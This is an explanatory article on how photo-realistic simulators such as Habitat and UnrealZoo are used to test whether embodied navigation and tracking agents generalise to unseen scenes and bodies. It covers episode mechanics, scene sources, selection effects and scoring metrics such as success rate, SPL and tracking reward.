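# Using photo-realistic simulators to test whether navigation and tracking agents generalise to new scenes and new bodies

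## What these tests try to measure

An embodied agent is a program that receives camera images or other sensor data and controls a real or simulated body. Examples include a program that drives a delivery robot and one that steers a video-game character from the character's own point of view. Researchers want to know whether such an agent can find its way through a building it has never entered, or still perform well when it controls a different robot. Testing on real robots is slow and expensive, so researchers do most of it in realistic 3D simulations. They train the agent in some virtual places and bodies, then change the place or the body and count how often the agent still succeeds.

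The policy is the trained function that turns what the agent senses into its next action. A scene is one 3D environment, such as a house, a factory or a stretch of landscape. The embodiment, or body, is what the agent controls, including its shape, camera position, possible actions and how it moves. Bodies vary widely. *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the simulator of that name, used an upright cylinder 0.2 m wide and 1.5 m tall. *UnrealZoo* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers 67 playable humans, animals, robots and vehicles for about 100 worlds built with the Unreal game engine.

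### The tasks

In point-goal navigation, the agent receives coordinates relative to its starting point and must reach them, which is trivial on an empty field but hard in a furnished building without a map. In object-goal navigation, it receives a category such as "refrigerator" and must find one, which takes some knowledge of what refrigerators look like and where people keep them. Both definitions come from *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the consensus document of a working group that tried to reconcile the field's incompatible test protocols.

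Object-goal navigation requires the agent to search for its target, which complicates scoring. The usual efficiency measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), gives less credit for a success the longer the agent's route is relative to the shortest one. *StopWatch* (2026) counters that no agent can know the shortest route to an object it has yet to find.

Vision-and-language navigation (VLN) means following a written route instruction using camera images. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) presents the Room-to-Room benchmark, which has 21,567 such instructions. One instruction is to go upstairs, past a piano and through an archway, and wait beside the moose antlers on a wall.

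Embodied visual tracking means following a moving target by steering one's own body and camera. *End-to-end Active Object Tracking and Its Real-world Deployment via Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2018) contrasts it with ordinary "passive" tracking, where software marks an object in video without controlling the camera. An active tracker that turns too late loses the target. Crowds make this harder because they contain distractors, other moving figures that can block the target or be mistaken for it.

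Success rate (SR) is the share of episodes that meet a benchmark's own success rule. These rules differ so much that success rates from different benchmarks can't be compared directly. Habitat's point-goal agent must stop within 0.2 m of its goal, a Room-to-Room agent must stop within 3 m, and an UnrealZoo tracker must last 500 steps.

### One episode

An episode is one run of a task, from a start position until success, failure or a time limit. In the episodes Savva and colleagues describe, the software puts the cylinder at a random spot, facing a random direction, and picks a goal it can reach on the same floor. The agent first receives a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, a depth image in some versions, and the reading of an idealised GPS and compass. The policy then returns one of four actions: turn left 10 degrees, turn right 10 degrees, move forward 0.25 m, or stop. After a move, the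 simulator checks for collisions, renders the view from the new position and sends it to the agent, and the cycle repeats. The episode ends when the agent stops or has used 500 actions. If nothing goes wrong, a 10 m route with one right-angled corner takes 50 actions, made up of 40 forward moves, nine turns and a stop.

The stop action matters because an agent that merely wanders past the goal has not recognised it, which is why Anderson and colleagues' working group insisted on it. In unfamiliar Room-to-Room buildings, Anderson and colleagues' best baseline came close enough to the goal in 28.4% of episodes but stopped there in only 21.8%.

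Tracking uses the same loop, except that each update also moves the target and any distractors. Whether they move while the policy is still computing depends on the simulator. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) describes one in which the game engine carries out an action, sends back a screen image and then stands still until the next action arrives. Slow computation therefore doesn't hurt tracking in this simulator, though it would be a serious handicap when following a real pedestrian.

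Simulators also differ in how the body carries out an action. Habitat moves its cylindrical body kinematically, placing it where the action would take it or letting it slide along any obstacle in the way, without simulating forces, balance or slipping. Physics-based platforms use a locomotion controller, a lower-level program that turns commands such as "forward" into wheel or leg motion, so the robot can trip. Many platforms of both kinds also keep a navigation mesh, a map of walkable surfaces that the simulator uses to plan paths and measure shortest routes.

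### Seen and unseen

These tests measure generalisation, which is how well an agent performs in scenes or with bodies that were absent from its training. An unseen, or held-out, scene or body is one that researchers keep out of the policy's training data and use only for testing. A zero-shot test puts the policy in a new setting with no further training there. None of this was standard in 2018. Anderson and colleagues' working group found that some researchers tested agents in entirely new environments, others gave them days or weeks of practice in the test scene, and a few allowed some minutes of exploration first. The group asked researchers to measure and report this prior exposure.

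On the Room-to-Room benchmark, Anderson and colleagues trained a policy in 61 buildings and tested it on new instructions, some in those same buildings and some in 11 others. It succeeded in 38.6% of episodes in the familiar buildings and 21.8% in the unfamiliar ones. An agent that set off in a random direction scored about 16% in both, so the unfamiliar buildings were probably not much harder in themselves. The policy's advantage over the random agent shrank from about 23 percentage points to less than 6, so most of what it had learned was apparently specific to the 61 training buildings.

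Unseen scenes and bodies vary in how new they are, especially bodies. A slightly taller version of a familiar humanoid is an unseen body, and so is a robot dog. *MimicAll* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated humanoids imitate recorded human motion, scores new bodies from known robot families separately from bodies whose families were absent from training. Holding out a body properly can also require removing more than its movements from the training data. *Cross-Embodiment Motion Planning by Coupling Body-Agnostic World Model with Differentiable Ego-Dynamics* (2026), which trains on seven robots and tests on two more, also removes the test robots' camera positions.

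The navigation methods that *Image2Sim* (2026) uses for comparison all train and test inside Habitat, so even in unseen houses, the agents encounter the same renderer and collision rules as in training.

### The grid

Scene and body can each be seen or unseen, which gives four test conditions. Here are three imaginary policies with invented success rates, in per cent:

| Policy | Seen scene, seen body | Unseen scene, seen body | Seen scene, unseen body | Unseen scene, unseen body | Average |
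|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 85 | 45 | 67.5 |
| B | 90 | 85 | 50 | 45 | 67.5 |
| C | 90 | 85 | 85 | 10 | 67.5 |

The three policies have the same average but need different fixes. Policy A loses 40 points in a new scene and 5 with a new body, so it presumably needs more varied scenes in training. Policy B has the opposite problem. Policy C loses only 5 points from either change alone but falls to 10% when both occur together. Someone who had tested the two changes only separately would add the two losses and expect about 80%.

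Testing only the hardest condition does not help much either, since A and B both score 45% there. The average also depends on the mix of episodes. If 90% of policy A's episodes were in seen scenes, split evenly between the two bodies, its average would be 83.5% with no change to the policy.

Published benchmarks rarely test every combination of seen and unseen scenes and bodies. Room-to-Room compares seen with unseen buildings but has only one body, a movable camera. *Beyond Isolation* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniNavBench, which holds out 58 of 170 scenes and reports results separately for a wheeled, a four-legged and a humanoid robot, an improvement on a single average. But it tests other groups' trained models without retraining them. It gives no score for a seen body in a seen scene on the same platform, so there is no baseline for measuring how much a model's performance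 drops.

The cleanest way to show that a failure is due to the body is to change only the body. *XEWorld* (2026) does this for programs that predict what a robot arm's camera will show, using paired data in which only the robot differs. This is harder in navigation, because an agent with a different body soon takes a different path and then sees different things.

### Why simulate, and what "photo-realistic" means

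Savva and colleagues give the standard reasons for not training on real robots. Training can't run faster than real time, half-trained robots can hurt people and break things, the hardware costs money, and rare situations are hard to set up and even harder to reproduce. They gave each of their learned agents 75 million steps of practice, which would take a real robot more than two years at one step per second without stopping.

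Repeatability is the reason most relevant to testing. Sun and colleagues store starting states, pedestrian routes and random seeds in configuration files, so another laboratory can rerun the same episode. A simulator also supplies exact ground truth without manual measurement: the depth of every pixel, the outline of every object and the length of the shortest path. In *UnrealCV*, an early example of using such data, Qiu and Yuille (2016) pointed a virtual camera at one sofa from a range of angles and ran a standard object detector on the images. The detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1, varied from 0.1 to 1.0 with the viewpoint, though a person would have recognised the sofa every time.

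Roboticists have long been suspicious of simulation. Anderson and colleagues' working group quoted the old saying that "simulations are doomed to succeed" and agreed that the suspicion was fair, but still recommended simulation to make experiments reproducible.

"Photo-realistic" describes how a simulator's images look, not how things in it move. UnrealZoo's worlds have artist-made lighting and textures, but a character there opens a door by triggering an animation, without touching a handle. According to *NavVerse* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), simulators have generally favoured either visual or physical fidelity. Realistic behaviour is separate from both. The scanned homes behind Room-to-Room consist of real photographs, but Anderson and colleagues noticed that the homes are spotless, often luxurious and almost empty of people and animals. An agent could do very well there without ever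 having to wait for someone to get out of the way.

### A short history

Robotics simulators existed long before 2016, but Qiu and Yuille found that they favoured physical accuracy over visual realism, which made them poorly suited to vision research. Video games looked more realistic but were less physically accurate. UnrealCV was a plug-in that let outside programs move the camera, change the lighting and read out the ground truth in worlds made with Unreal Engine 4. The first version of AI2-THOR appeared in the same month as UnrealCV, in *Target-driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It had 32 rooms that artists had modelled on photographs, and by the end of 2017 it had 120. Luo and colleagues used UnrealCV to help train a tracker in virtual worlds, then ran it on a small wheeled robot that followed its target indoors and outdoors.

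Scans of real buildings came next. *Matterport3D* (Chang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) released 10,800 panoramas of 90 buildings, and Room-to-Room used them directly. This kept the images real, but the agent could only jump along a graph between the points where a tripod had stood, about 2.25 m apart on average. Habitat used 3D surface reconstructions of the same buildings. An agent could stop anywhere in them, and the simulator could render thousands of frames a second, but the reconstructions had holes and missing windows.

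Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, moved the Room-to-Room instructions into Habitat and removed the navigation graph used in the earlier tests. With the graph, the agent had known where it could walk, even in supposedly unseen buildings, had moved past obstacles without error, and had known its exact position. Without it, a route of four to six jumps became about 55 small actions, and the best agent reached the goal in roughly a third of episodes in unseen buildings. They concluded that the earlier scores had probably been inflated.

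In *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) introduced VLN-PE, which runs the same kind of task on simulated humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots that, unlike the earlier agents, can fall or get stuck. Existing models' success rates fell by 34% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 33%. OmniNavBench, released in 2026, chains several tasks into one instruction. The best of the four models that Sun and colleagues tested completed 8.74% of episodes on the robot where it did best. NavVerse added routes that lead out of a building into the street. On those routes, the best object-goal result that Wu and colleagues obtained without further training was 8.42%.

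For tracking, by contrast, *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* (2026) reports a success rate of 1.00 in two UnrealZoo settings, over 100 episodes each and without extra training in either. One setting used unfamiliar targets. These two settings therefore no longer distinguish between good trackers. On EVT-Bench, another tracking benchmark, the same model reaches 87.9% on the single-target task but only 41.2% when there are distractors.

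Newer tests check whether agents confuse one person with another. *TrackWAM* (2026) introduces ForkTrack-Bench, which has tasks with distractors and with targets whose paths diverge, across several robot bodies and camera positions. Its 912 indoor scenes are synthetic but use 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique for rebuilding real places from photographs as many small coloured blobs that software can render from new viewpoints. The blobs don't block a robot's movement, so each scene also has a separate, invisible collision surface.

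## How the virtual worlds and bodies are built

Zhong and colleagues bought UnrealZoo's scenes from the Unreal Engine Marketplace, an online shop where artists sell ready-made 3D content, mostly for games. They spent a five-figure sum over two years, choosing scenes by their public reviews and by how much they differed from one another. The collection includes supermarkets, train stations, factories, temples, castles and science-fiction interiors.

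### Scenes and their tags

Each scene has a scale tag. An indoor scene covers at most one full floor, and a building scene covers one building and its immediate surroundings. A community scene, such as a village or a container yard, has several buildings. A landscape scene is a large natural area, a city district or a whole small town. The collection has 35 landscape scenes, 28 community scenes, 23 building scenes and 15 indoor scenes. These add up to 101, although the paper gives the total as 100. The largest scene is a medieval countryside of 16 square kilometres.

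The category tag shows whether a scene has interiors, exteriors or both, and 46 scenes have both. Other tags cover spatial structure (flat, steep or multi-floor, for example), dynamics such as snow, fire or doors that open, and the culture and period of the architecture. UnrealZoo's online gallery has filters for all of these and for supported bodies, tasks and engine version. A researcher could use the tags to train a policy on flat ground and test it on steep ground. But steep scenes are probably also larger and more often outdoors, so a lower score there could be due to the size or the outdoor setting as well as the slope.

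A simulator can also have fewer distinct places than maps. The six-map sample on UnrealZoo's *Download UE Binaries* page includes a container yard and a suburb, each in a day version and a night version. Training an agent on one version and testing it on the other would show how well it handles new lighting in a familiar place.

### What a body consists of

The 67 bodies are 19 humans, 27 animals, 14 four-legged robots, 3 cars, 3 motorcycles and 1 drone. UnrealZoo also has a flying camera with no physical form, which the total apparently leaves out.

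Each body has a skeleton with a surface mesh and textures, a camera at its own viewpoint, an animation system that moves it, and a navigation system. The camera can return colour images, depth, the direction each surface faces, and a mask that marks the outline of every object. Users can write Python commands to change a body's size, appearance and camera position, or to add and remove bodies to make a crowd.

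The set of actions depends on the task. In the navigation task described in *Supplement Material for UnrealZoo*, the agent can move forward or backward, turn left or right, jump, crouch or stay put, and two jumps in a row make it climb. In the tracking task, the policy outputs a turning rate of up to 30 degrees per second in either direction and a speed of up to 1 m/s forward or backward, which is slower than most people walk.

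The navigation system uses a navigation mesh, which lets the game engine's built-in controller steer a body around obstacles without a trained policy. In the city map, Zhong and colleagues marked the roads and pavements by hand, so the controller tends to route pedestrians and animals along the pavement and vehicles along the road.

Most commands for movement, navigation and appearance are the same for every type of body, according to UnrealZoo's *Interactive embodied agents* page. This makes it easy to connect an existing policy to a new body, but it may also make the new body less challenging than it looks. If a horse and a human both take a turning rate and a speed as commands, and stored animations move the legs, the policy mainly has to adjust to a different camera height, size and pace.

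### From a Python command to an image

Users receive UnrealZoo as a compiled program, or binary, that contains the scenes, the bodies and a plug-in called UnrealCV+, which is a faster version of UnrealCV. The policy runs in a separate Python program. A layer of software between the two follows the OpenAI Gym format, a common convention in which a program sends an action and gets back an observation and a reward. One step works like this:

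1. The policy outputs an action, such as a turning rate and a speed.
2. The Gym layer translates the action into UnrealCV+ commands for that body.
3. The Python client sends the commands to the binary.
4. The plug-in reads the commands, moves the body and has the engine render the requested images.
5. The images return to Python, and the Gym layer passes them to the policy as the next observation.

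A text file for each task specifies the scene, the bodies, their cameras, the permitted actions and the safe starting points. To use a new Unreal scene in an existing task, a researcher only has to write a new file. The name of each test includes its main settings. For example, "UnrealTrack-Greek_Island-ContinuousColor-v0" in UnrealZoo's code repository is a tracking task on the Greek island map in which the policy outputs continuous speeds and receives colour images.

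The original UnrealCV was designed for producing images, and it slowed down when several agents acted at once because every command needed its own round trip between Python and the engine. UnrealCV+ can send a batch of commands in one message and receive all the results together. Zhong and colleagues also made the engine render depth images and object masks in parallel. Averaged over six scenes, these changes raised the frame rate with ten agents from 8 to 16 frames per second. The rate for object masks rose from 70 to 154, and the rate for colour images rose from 74 to 83.

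The supplement gives frame rates for individual scenes, measured at 640 by 480 pixels on a computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. Five of the six are shown here, in frames per second:

| Scene | Objects | Area | Colour image | 2 agents | 6 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract room | 71 | 2,440 m² | 85 | 94 | 40 | 27 |
| Supermarket | 2,839 | 11,700 m² | 99 | 70 | 33 | 19 |
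| Suburb by day | 2,469 | 23,100 m² | 79 | 53 | 27 | 17 |
| Greek island | 3,174 | 448,800 m² | 82 | 52 | 23 | 16 |
| Medieval countryside | 8,534 | 16 km² | 70 | 29 | 14 | 10 |

The colour-image column comes from calling one function 1,000 times, and the agent columns come from the Gym layer, so the two aren't directly comparable. In the abstract room, for example, two agents appear to run faster than a single camera. Area seems to have little effect on speed. The Greek island is about 19 times the size of the suburb but runs at nearly the same speed, perhaps because the two have similar numbers of objects. Adding agents slows the simulator far more than increasing the area does.

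These rates are low for training. At 70 frames per second, rendering the images for Savva and colleagues' 75 million training steps would take more than 12 days. UnrealZoo includes a tool that reduces this time by running several copies at once. Zhong and colleagues measured the averages in version 4.27 of the engine, and newer scenes may be slower because the Unreal Engine 5 sample has ray tracing and global illumination (simulated indirect light) switched on by default. Unreal Engine's site describes version 5.8 as the last planned major release before version 6, so the published speeds come from an engine two generations behind the one in development.

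The Gym layer also has wrappers, which are small add-ons that change a test. One sets the number of characters, so the same street can be empty or crowded. Another changes how fast simulated time passes, which sets how many decisions the policy makes per simulated second. Without it, the decision rate would depend partly on the computer, and a tracker could get a worse score just because it ran on an older graphics card. A third varies the surroundings, and on one training map its options include different lighting, obstacles, layouts and textures.

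### Other platforms on the same engine

UnrealZoo is no longer the only large collection built on Unreal Engine. *TongSIM* (2025) describes a platform on version 5.6 with 115 scenes, which people can also enter with a virtual-reality headset. For *VirtualEnv*, Swain, Han and colleagues (2026) also started from marketplace content, but they bought objects and assembled the scenes themselves, partly by hand and partly with layout-generating software. Their library has more than 20,000 objects, and they favoured ones that an agent can open, pick up or move.

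VirtualEnv users can edit a scene by typing a request such as "put a key inside the box". A vision-language model, which handles both text and images, turns the request into a structured edit. The software adds the edit to the scene graph, which lists the objects and their relations. It then renders the scene and checks the image against the graph for mistakes. The same process can build an escape room from a written description. In the hardest of these puzzles, the agent gets one true clue and one false one.

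VirtualEnv mostly tests planning. Its agents issue high-level commands, such as walking to a named container, and the platform carries out the movement. The best of the paper's language models, all now old, completed a television-watching task in 88% of attempts but found a requested object in only 70%. The most common failure, repeatedly returning to the same rooms, made up 30% of the total. Because these agents never have to learn to steer through a doorway, their success rates are not comparable with those of UnrealZoo's trackers.

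The paper also reports a blind survey in which 31 people ranked five platforms by visual realism, from 5 (most realistic) to 1. VirtualEnv averaged 4.46. UnrealZoo was not among the five. The survey is decent evidence that Unreal Engine 5 scenes can look more realistic than those in Habitat or AI2-THOR, but it did not test whether a policy trained on Unreal Engine 5 scenes works better.

### Four ways to get a scene

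Scenes built by artists, such as those in UnrealZoo, look good and can depict almost anything, including places that would be difficult or dangerous to scan. Their main weakness as test material is that most aren't copies of real places, so nobody can check them for errors such as a medieval countryside's paths being too wide or its steps too regular. Each scene also takes skilled work, so collections tend to have about a hundred scenes rather than thousands.

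Scans capture the layouts and furniture of real buildings, but the reconstructions have errors. When Wang and colleagues converted 90 Matterport3D buildings for VLN-PE, they found gaps in the floors. These gaps probably mattered little in Habitat, where the agent's body is a sliding cylinder, but a walking robot could put a foot through one and fall or get stuck. Volunteers helped repair all the gaps by hand. Wang and colleagues also judged the scans too visually similar, so they added ten synthetic homes and one laboratory rebuilt with Gaussian splatting.

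Procedural generation uses rules or a language model to produce scenes automatically. *EnvDreamer* (Swain, Han and Torralba, 2026) extends VirtualEnv with procedural generation and releases 20,000 indoor scenes. A language model writes a floor plan and a list of furniture, software builds them in Unreal Engine 5, and automatic checks test for collisions, blocked routes and impossible tasks. Each scene takes two to five minutes to generate, and about 70% pass at the default setting. The usual faults are overlapping furniture, rooms with no connection to the rest of the home, and targets that the agent can't reach. Some odd scenes still pass, such as one with a chair that is technically reachable but appears stuck in a corner of the room.

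A large number of scenes provides less variety when they all come from one generator. EnvDreamer makes every wall and floor by stretching the same cube, and its rooms are rectangular. Most of its homes have three to six rooms and 40 to 120 m² of usable floor. The same generator made the training homes, so a held-out EnvDreamer home is new to the policy only in a fairly narrow sense.

Tests on other people's scenes are more informative. In the EnvDreamer experiments, a simple object-finding agent was trained on 5,000 to 20,000 generated scenes, then tested elsewhere with no further training. When trained on all 20,000, it succeeded in 76.9% of episodes in AI2-THOR's artist-made rooms but only 9.7% in HM3D, a set of scanned homes. Part of the gap arises because HM3D is difficult, and the same kind of agent reached only about 7% even when trained there. Still, quadrupling the number of generated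 scenes raised success by less than 2 percentage points on HM3D, compared with nearly 15 on RoboTHOR, another test set.

The paper argues that quality matters more than quantity, and that 10,000 checked scenes are at least as good as 20,000 unchecked ones. Its figures don't quite support this, because the larger unchecked set did slightly better on all four test sets, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. Checking is still worthwhile, because with equal numbers of scenes the checked set did better by about 1 point on HM3D and by about 3.5 to 7 points on the other three.

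Gaussian splatting usually gives more convincing images than a conventional scan. *HumanoidVLN* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) combines splatted and artist-made interiors in 87 scenes for testing two-legged robots. For the splatted scenes, software works out where each photograph was taken and fits coloured blobs called Gaussians to the photographs. It then renders depth images from the blobs and merges them into the collision surface.

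The robot's camera view and its physical contacts therefore come from different versions of the place, and the two can disagree. If the collision surface lacks a chair leg, the robot can walk through a leg that is visible to its camera, and if the surface has an extra lump, the robot trips where the camera shows no obstacle. Pham and colleagues changed the fitting procedure to make depth and surface direction agree better, which should reduce such errors. Without checking for these errors, evaluators can't assume that the policy caused every collision in a splatted scene.

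### How selection limits the results

No benchmark here draws its scenes at random from the places where a robot might work. UnrealZoo's mix depends on what artists chose to sell, what buyers liked and what Zhong and colleagues thought would add variety. People reviewing scenery for a game presumably care more about looks than about whether the corridors are the right width. A varied set like this is good for finding weaknesses and for comparing two policies fairly on the same scenes. Researchers can't use it to estimate how often a policy would succeed in "the open world", because nobody knows how the sample relates to that world.

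Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of episodes in landscape and community scenes but only 40% in building and indoor scenes. With the same number of episodes in each UnrealZoo scene, its average would be 65%. A hospital that wanted an indoor robot could expect a success rate closer to 40%, provided the hospital resembles UnrealZoo's interiors.

Other benchmarks deliberately remove difficult cases. Pham and colleagues kept only scenes with more than 100 m² of walkable floor, which excludes most small flats, and replaced any route that the robot could not complete stably. Wang and colleagues dropped every Room-to-Room route with stairs because their locomotion controller could not climb them reliably, leaving 1,347 test routes in unfamiliar buildings. These exclusions are practical, since a route that no available robot can walk is a poor test of whether the policy understood the instruction.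 But people quoting the resulting success rates often won't mention that they apply only to roomy places or level routes.

Licences also limit what other laboratories can change. The marketplace terms prevent Zhong and colleagues from publishing the editable scenes, so they distribute a binary. Other laboratories can rerun the tests and change whatever the commands allow, such as lighting, characters and movable objects. They can't open a factory in the Unreal editor and widen one aisle to see whether the policy stops getting stuck, although that would be one of the best ways to find out why it failed. UnrealZoo's *Import Custom Assets* page now explains how to load one's own content into the binary, so a researcher can add a new obstacle but still can't edit the purchased scene. Zhong and colleagues say they may build replacements from free content or negotiate special licences.

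The collection contains 100 scenes and 67 bodies, but the published experiments used far fewer. Zhong and colleagues collected tracking data in 8 scenes and tested in 16 others. Their navigation experiments used two scenes, at least one of which was not in either tracking set, so the total is about 25. One of the 8 training scenes, the abstract room in the table above, contains geometric shapes with random patterns and is not meant to be photo-realistic. The trackers had only two kinds of body, a human and a robot dog.

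## How runs are scored and how certain a score is

A benchmark scores each episode with a few numbers, usually whether the agent succeeded and how efficiently, and averages them over all episodes. The formulas are short, and most of the difficulty comes from deciding what counts as a success and from the small number of scenes, bodies and training runs that an average usually covers.

### Success rate and SPL

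Let S be 1 when an episode meets the benchmark's success rule and 0 when it doesn't. Over N episodes, with Σ meaning the sum over all of them, the success rate is

SR = (1/N) × Σ S

SPL also uses L, the length of the shortest route from the start to the goal, and P, the length of the route the agent took:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ [S × L / max(P, L)]

A success on the shortest route scores 1, a success on a route twice as long scores 0.5, and a failure scores 0. Here is an invented test with four episodes:

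| Episode | Shortest route (L) | Route taken (P) | Success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 10 m | Yes | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 m | 20 m | Yes | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6 m | 8 m | Yes | 0.75 |
| 4 | 12 m | 11 m | No | 0 |

The success rate is 75% and SPL is 2.25 / 4, or 0.56. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives 0.75, the average score of the successful episodes alone. This average helps distinguish an agent that often fails from one that succeeds but takes long routes.

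In episode 4, the agent stopped 1 m short of the goal, just outside this test's success radius. Under Room-to-Room's 3 m rule, the same run would be a success. It would score 1.00, because with the "max" in the formula, a route shorter than L counts as L. SPL for the whole test would rise from 0.56 to 0.81.

*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists this all-or-nothing scoring among SPL's known faults. A little noise in a robot's movements can make it stop just inside the radius on one run and just outside on the next, so two nearly identical runs score 1 and 0. Turning on the spot doesn't lower the score, since it adds no distance. Detours also lower SPL more on short routes: a 2 m detour halves the score on a 2 m route but lowers it by only 9% on a 20 m route.

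Anderson and colleagues' working group expected an SPL of 0.5 to be a good result in complex, unfamiliar places, and suggested measuring people for comparison. Zhong and colleagues measured people on two UnrealZoo maps. On the rooftop map, their trained agent succeeded in 32% of episodes with an SPL of 0.10, so its successful runs averaged about 0.31. People always succeeded on that map and had an SPL of 0.97. However, according to *Supplement Material for UnrealZoo*, the ten volunteers first looked around the map freely and learned where the target was, so 0.97 is closer to an upper limit than to what a person would score in an unfamiliar place.

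### Why SPL is hard to compare across bodies

The shortest route depends on the body. Suppose a low wall stands between the start and the goal. A body that can climb the wall has a 4 m route, while a wheeled robot must go 20 m around the end. If the evaluator uses 4 m as the shortest route for both, a flawless run by the wheeled robot scores 0.2. If the evaluator uses 20 m for both, a climbing body that takes the 20 m route scores a perfect 1, even though it missed the shortcut.

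Using a separate shortest route for each body removes both errors, but each body's SPL then measures how close it came to its own best route. The climber and the wheeled robot can both score 1 although one travelled five times as far as the other. This is a reasonable way to judge the policies, but a poor way to choose a robot for the job because it ignores that difference in distance.

Narrow gaps cause the same problem for wide bodies, which may be unable to reach some goals. If the evaluator drops unreachable goals separately for each body, the bodies are tested on different sets of goals.

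On UnrealZoo's rooftop map, the trained agent learned to climb a box and a wall and jump over an obstacle, which gave it a short path to the goal. A navigation mesh made for walking would miss such a path unless someone had added the jumps and climbs to it. To compare bodies fairly, an evaluator would therefore need to state how they found the shortest route for each one. It would be safer to compare success rates on episodes that every body can complete and report distances in metres alongside them.

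Even when two bodies can use the same routes, the shortest route may not be the fastest. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, compared simulated robots that must stop to turn with ones that can turn while moving. In a hypothetical case with their top speed of 0.25 m/s and turning rate of 10 degrees per second, a robot that follows a tight 10 m route around a corner and stops to turn 90 degrees would take 49 seconds, while one that takes a wider 11 m curve without stopping would take 44. The slower robot would get an SPL of 1.00 and the faster one 0.91.

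Their alternative replaces distance with time. A successful run scores T / max(C, T), where C is the time the robot took and T is the shortest time that body could have taken. If the best possible time for a robot that can curve is 44 seconds, it scores 1.00 for taking the wide curve and would score 0.90 for stopping at the corner.

Finding T takes more work than finding L because a navigation mesh records where a body can go but not how quickly it can turn there. Yokoyama and colleagues wrote a planner that scatters random points over the free space and joins each to the network of earlier points by the fastest collision-free curve. Whenever a new point offers a quicker way to reach an old one, the planner changes the connection. The planner's route approaches the fastest one as the number of points grows. The method can handle other bodies if someone supplies a model of how each one moves,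 which is manageable for a wheeled robot and much harder for UnrealZoo's horse or elephant.

### Reward, return and episode length in tracking

Tracking has no fixed goal to reach, so SPL doesn't apply. *LightNav-0* (2026), which trains one model for several navigation tasks, argues that tracking should depend on keeping the target visible at the right distance throughout the episode, rather than on any final event. UnrealZoo's tracking reward does roughly this. At each step, the agent receives

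reward = 1 − |ρ − 2.5 m| / ρmax − |θ| / θmax

where ρ is the distance to the target and θ is the target's angle from straight ahead. A target exactly 2.5 m in front earns the full 1 point.

The two maxima come from the camera's field of view, but the supplement doesn't list their values. The tracking region of Gym-UnrealCV, an older benchmark in the same family, can serve as an example. It is a 90-degree sector reaching 7.5 m, so ρmax is 7.5 m and θmax is 45 degrees. If the target is 4 m away and 9 degrees to the left, the distance penalty is 1.5 / 7.5 and the angle penalty is 9 / 45. Both are 0.2, so the reward is 0.6. If the target is in the far corner of the sector, the reward is −0.67.

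The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so it can't exceed 500. Episode length is the number of steps before the episode ends, and an episode succeeds if it lasts all 500 steps. According to *VLM Can Be a Good Assistant* (2025), agents usually fail under this kind of protocol by losing sight of the target for more than 50 steps in a row.

That failure rule is lenient. In principle, a tracker could see its target only once every 51 steps, or about ten steps in the whole episode, and still succeed. Its return would be low, which is a good reason to report both success and return.

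Success rate and return also differ in practice. In four UnrealZoo scenes without distractors, Zhong and colleagues' best tracker, trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 76% of episodes. Its average return was 321 over 468 steps, or about 0.69 per step. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, succeeded in 28%, but its return averaged only 2 over 228 steps. So it often kept the target in view without keeping it near the ideal position. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because its prompt included an instruction to stay neither too far nor too close, but not the ideal distance of 2.5 m.

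Episode length has the opposite meaning in navigation, where a quick arrival is good and a long episode usually means that the agent is lost. UnrealZoo's navigation task allows 2,000 steps, yet GPT-4o averaged only 369 on the factory map while failing 80% of its episodes. If every failure had run to the limit, the average would have been at least 1,600. Either that map had a much lower, unstated limit or many failures ended early for some other unstated reason, so its episode lengths aren't comparable with those from the rooftop map.

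### What counts as success

EVT-Bench, the other main tracking benchmark here, comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TrackVLA*. It scores a tracker by where it is at the end. The episode finishes when the target person reaches their destination or when the agent bumps into them. OmniNavBench instead checks where the agent stops after an instruction with several parts. Here are the rules side by side:

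| Test | What counts as success | What the rule can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| UnrealZoo tracking | The episode lasts 500 steps | Repeated short losses of the target |
| UnrealZoo navigation | Within 3 m of the target object and facing within 30 degrees of it, in 2,000 steps | Whether the agent knows it has arrived |
| EVT-Bench | Facing the target from 1 to 3 m away at the end | Everything before the end, except a collision with the target |
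| OmniNavBench | Stopping within 2 m of the final goal | Whether the agent carried out the earlier parts of the instruction |

UnrealZoo's navigation task has no stop action, contrary to the working group's advice. The agent also receives the target's relative position throughout, so it doesn't need to recognise the target, unlike an agent in ordinary object-goal navigation.

The two tracking rules can give opposite results for the same run. Suppose a tracker stays close behind a man for 500 steps but drops back at the last moment and finishes 3.5 m away. It succeeds in UnrealZoo and fails in EVT-Bench. Another tracker loses him for 60 steps, finds him again and finishes 2 m behind him. It fails under the usual 50-step rule and succeeds in EVT-Bench. Both rules are valid, but they catch different problems, such as a security robot losing its target for 60 steps or a luggage robot finishing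 half a metre too far back.

EVT-Bench also reports tracking rate, the share of steps in which the agent is successfully tracking the target, and collision rate, the share of episodes that end because the agent hits the target. Collisions with walls, furniture or bystanders don't count towards the collision rate, so a low rate doesn't mean the robot would be safe in a crowd.

Rankings can change with the choice of score. Tracking rate reflects how steadily an agent follows its target, while success rate reflects how often it is in the right place at the end of an episode. Among the single-target results collected in *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking*, Qwen-RobotNav has the highest tracking rate, 90.0%, and a success rate of 77.4%. TrackVLA, the model that Wang, Zhang and colleagues released with EVT-Bench, has a lower tracking rate, 78.6%, but a higher success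 rate, 85.1%.

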